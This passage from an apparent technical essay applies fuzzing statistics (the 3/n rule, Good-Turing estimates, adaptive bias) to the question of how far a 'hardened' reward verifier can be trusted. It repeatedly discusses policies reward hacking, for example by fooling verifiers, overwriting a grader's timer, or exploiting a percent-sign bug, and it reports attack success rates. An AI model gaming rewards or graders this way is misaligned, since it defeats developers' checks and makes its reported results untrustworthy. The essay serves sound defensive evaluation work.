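| Maths | 120 | 2.5% | 25,000 |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |

The true rates could all be zero, but a few hundred tests can't distinguish a perfect verifier from one that would reward thousands of wrong outputs during training.

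### Why 500 tests may count as eight

Even these limits are too optimistic, because the formula assumes independent tests and Ray generated the outputs from templates. For JSON tool calls, Ray lists eight kinds of mutation, such as a wrong tool name or a duplicate field. As Ray added repairs, the number of wrong outputs that still passed fell from 437 to 374, 187, 124, 62 and finally 0. These numbers are almost exactly 7, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 0 eighths of 500, so each repair seems to have stopped one or more whole kinds of mutation.

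If outputs of the same kind always pass or fail together, 500 outputs of eight kinds provide about as much information as eight outputs. With n = 8, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 31 percent instead of 0.6 percent. Even the higher limit assumes that the eight kinds are a random sample of the mistakes a policy might make, but Ray chose them to match the planted bugs.

Partial dependence also matters. Survey statisticians approximate the effective number of tests as:

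n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tests per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With about 62 outputs per kind and a correlation of 0.1, the 500 tests provide about as much information as 70 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 4 percent.

Ray repeated the experiment on ten random samples, but all ten came from the same fixed pool, so they are not 5,000 independent tests. A single template can also determine the result. All ten of math-verify's disputed acceptances came from one template, and without it the result would have been 0 of 50.

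Ray states that a result of zero applies only to the generated cases and that the templates don't represent what a trained language model would write.

Sampling from the starting policy on randomly chosen prompts avoids the template problem, but it doesn't account for how training changes the policy. Suppose 30,000 such samples contain no false acceptance, which puts the upper limit on the false acceptance rate at 1 in 10,000. There is a 22 percent chance that this test would miss an exploit the policy produces once in 20,000 attempts. If training then doubled the exploit's frequency every 20 steps, it would make up half of all outputs after about 270 steps. That is 5,000 times the upper limit, which was correct only for the starting policy.

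### Estimating what is still undiscovered

The 3/n limit ignores everything about the tests except that none of them revealed an error. Fuzzing researchers have an estimate that also uses the rare behaviours a search has seen. It comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on German naval codes in the Second World War and wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a key they had not seen before. Their estimate is:

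chance of something new ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of keys that occurred exactly once. If many keys have occurred only once, many others probably have not occurred yet. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests the estimate in a simulation. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had occurred once, so the estimate was 802/2,000, or 40.1 percent. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2 percent used a new key.

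*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this to fuzzing by treating program behaviours like species that an ecologist discovers in a forest. A species can be defined as the path a run takes through the program, together with whether the run revealed an error. An error that nobody has found is then an undiscovered species, so the chance that the next test reveals one can't exceed the chance that it discovers a new species.

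The earlier checker with the percent-sign bug can serve as an example. The key is 42, and the checker accepts any percentage within 5 of it. Suppose a black-box fuzzer makes 10,000 independent random edits to "Final answer: 90" and gets these (invented) results:

| Behaviour | Reward | Times seen |
|---|---|---|
| Marker missing | 0 | 8,100 |
| Number unreadable | 0 | 1,450 |
| Plain number, wrong | 0 | 447 |
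| Plain number, correct | 1 | 2 |
| Percentage more than 5 from the key | 0 | 1 |

One behaviour occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next edit does something new is 1 in 10,000. The fuzzer has not produced the false acceptance "Final answer: 40%", so the chance that the next edit produces it should be no higher than that. This estimate may be quite accurate for the fuzzer. But a policy trained on percentage questions might put a percent sign after most of its answers, and it would trigger the bug whenever it was wrong by 5 or less.

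The estimate of 1 in 10,000 is a best guess, whereas the 3/n limit for the same tests is 3 in 10,000. If every observed behaviour had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, which a finite number of tests cannot justify.

In a real test, Böhme ran AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred once, giving an estimate of 7 in a million. After 24 hours, 95 paths had occurred once in 124.8 million inputs, and the estimate was below 1 in a million. A second formula estimates how many paths remain undiscovered from the number that occurred once (f₁) and twice (f₂):

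undiscovered paths ≈ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

At 12 hours this gave 447² / (2 × 70), or about 1,430, on top of the 4,944 already found, for an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week AFL had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408, so the 12-hour total was probably about 18 percent too high.

### The bias that adaptive search adds

Counting new branches instead of paths can make the estimate useless, because one input may reach hundreds of new branches. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the 100th input takes a long, unusual path. The number of branches seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives an estimated probability of more than 10. They instead count the inputs that reached a branch no other input had reached. Three of the 100 inputs did, so their estimate is 3 percent.

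On eight programs tested by a black-box fuzzer, the newer estimator's median error was a fifth of the Good-Turing estimator's. Both still overstated the measured chance of hitting a bug on four programs with known crashes, the newer one by a factor of roughly 40 to 350 and Good-Turing by a factor of more than 100 on every program. Overestimates waste testing time but don't make a program look safer than it is.

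Coverage-guided fuzzers cause the opposite and more dangerous error. The estimate assumes that each behaviour's chance stays the same, but a coverage-guided fuzzer becomes more likely to find a bug as it saves inputs closer to it. In the earlier percent-sign search, the bug was several changes away from the first seed but only one away from the saved input "Final answer: 40". Statistics collected before the fuzzer saved that input would have made the bug look almost unreachable.

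A coverage-guided fuzzer's chance of finding a given error increases as it runs, a problem called adaptive bias. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators meant for black-box fuzzers substantially understate the risk for coverage-guided ones. An engineer who trusts them may stop the search when it needs to run orders of magnitude longer.

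Researchers have not solved this problem. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators designed for coverage-guided fuzzers. One was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and by about 2,600 on average. The other two were too high, by average factors of about 30 and 70. Another proposal is to wait until the number of branches that have occurred once equals the number that have occurred twice, on the theory that coverage feedback no longer helps much by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a plan to test this proposal, published before the experiments were run.

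### Assumptions that a training policy breaks

A policy in training is an adaptive search too. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, sets out the conditions under which a clean fuzzing result supports a statistical guarantee. Training can violate all of them:

| Assumption | How training can break it |
|---|---|
| All tests are independent draws from one distribution | Every update changes the distribution, and the changes depend on earlier rewards |
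| The oracle recognises every error | The policy may find outputs that fool both the verifier and the oracle |
| The search can produce the inputs that cause errors | The policy can write programs or commands that the fuzzer can't |
| The attacker has no more resources or skill than the tester | Training may make far more attempts, and the policy improves as it goes |

Böhme illustrates the third assumption with a phone app flaw that appears only when the battery is low. If the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, its estimate doesn't cover that flaw, however long the fuzzer runs. Similarly, a fuzzer that only edits answer text can't test whether a submission could overwrite the grader's timing function.

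The statistics can still be valid when a verifier sometimes changes its verdict on the same output, as long as the probability of each verdict stays the same. That probability may change if the verifier is a language model that its provider updates.

### What a hardening claim needs

These limits, together with the faults in published fuzzer comparisons, suggest what a developer should report when calling a verifier hardened:

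| What to report | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The search budget, and whether attackers could read the code | A short or blind search that sounds thorough |
| Repeated trials, with results for each task | A clean result by luck |
| A baseline: the same search on the original verifier, and a simple random search on the hardened one | A search too weak to find much anywhere |
| Attackers that took no part in the repairs | Repairs that fit one attacker's habits |
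| Exploits that the repairer never saw | Patches that block only known examples |
| The share of planted flaws that the search found | Blind spots in the search |
| The oracle's measured error rate | Exploits that nobody recognised |
| The share of correct solutions that the verifier rejects | A verifier that stops exploits by rejecting almost everything |

Claims about individual tasks require many repeated trials. When Zhong and colleagues label a task robust after three failed attacks, the upper limit on that attacker's success rate is still 63 percent. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports that, of the 295 tasks that Claude Opus 5 could originally exploit, 201 had no successful blind attack in three attempts after hardening. An exploit that works one time in five fails three times in a row about half the time, so Opus 5 can probably still exploit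 some of the 201. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes about 300 failed attempts per task, or some 60,000 for all 201. It is more practical to claim an average success rate over tasks picked at random.

What a search starts from can also make it look unsuccessful. *SoK* repeats the FuzzBench developers' advice not to compare fuzzers on starting inputs that already cover nearly everything the fuzzers can reach, because the fuzzers will add almost no coverage. An attacker that only varies exploits the developer has already patched will likewise find little.

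Planting flaws in the verifier shows whether the search could have found anything. Artificial bugs tend to be too easy to find, but *SoK* describes a more realistic benchmark, RevBugBench, which undoes the fixes for real bugs so that fuzzers can look for them again. A developer could likewise undo the verifier's repairs one at a time and check whether the search rediscovers each exploit. If it finds all 20 restored flaws, the upper limit on its miss rate is still 14 percent, and flaws that no search has ever found may be harder to find.

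An imperfect oracle raises the upper limit. If the oracle recognises a share s of false acceptances, a test reveals an error with probability p × s, so the limit on p becomes:

p_max ≈ 3 / (n × s)

With 500 independent tests and an oracle that recognises 60 percent of false acceptances, the limit rises from 0.6 percent to 1 percent. If the oracle shares the verifier's mistake, s is zero for that flaw and the tests give no limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises reviewers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects before accepting that there were none. To check what the oracle misses, people can label a random sample of the outputs that both it and the verifier accepted.

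The 3/n rule also applies to false rejections. If a verifier accepts 50 of 50 independent correct solutions, it may still reject up to 6 percent of other correct solutions. Solutions by one model often use the same method, so the limit could be much higher. When a sample contains no correct outputs, Ray rightly reports the false-rejection rate as not applicable instead of zero.

### One claim, rewritten

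The KernelBench results in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* could easily lead to an overclaim:

> Hardening has eliminated reward hacking on these KernelBench tasks.

The data support a longer statement:

Three models that were not used in the repairs attacked 53 hardened tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. Without access to the grading code, two models each failed in all 159 attempts, and the third succeeded in 2 percent. On the original tasks, the three models had succeeded in 51 to 93 percent of attempts. With access to the code, they still succeeded in 44 to 81 percent of attempts on the hardened tasks. The hardened verifiers accepted 91 to 98 percent of honest attempts, compared with 92 to 99 percent for the original verifiers. Nobody has trained a policy against the hardened verifiers.

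The statement would be more complete if it included the judge's error rate, the share of planted flaws that the attackers found, and the upper limit for 0 of 159. That limit would be 1.9 percent if the attempts were independent, but the tasks have similar graders, so one overlooked flaw could affect many of them at once.

### Is a limited claim still worth making?

A developer could reply that a training run doesn't need a guarantee that no exploit exists. Searches find the easy flaws first, and a policy probably does too, so removing those flaws may be enough for that run.

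There is some evidence that an audit's results can carry over to other models. Zhang's audit, which predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs, also worked on two other model families, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.70. Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker and a policy from the same generation of models will tend to think of the same exploits, so the attacker is unlikely to miss what the policy would find. Their argument is plausible but untested, and it applies less well to exploits that the policy learns through training.

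How useful a limited claim is depends on the length of the training run. One of Lyu and colleagues' runs used 76,800 rollouts. To show with 95 percent confidence that the starting policy produces rewarded exploits at a rate below one in 76,800, a developer would need to find none in about 230,000 samples, three times as many as the run used. Few developers would test a verifier on more outputs than they plan to train on.

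A weaker claim needs far fewer samples. In those experiments, exploitation began only after a pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. Finding no exploit in about 2,300 samples would show that the starting policy, if it never changed, would earn fewer than 100 false rewards over the run. The real number could be higher because each reward makes the exploit more frequent, and other models may need fewer rewards to adopt an exploit. Still, a test this size could rule out the exploits most likely to take over early.

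The argument works best when the search tries the same kinds of output that the policy produces. If a fuzzer made random edits and found no exploit in a billion tests, a policy would be no less likely to replace the KernelBench timer.
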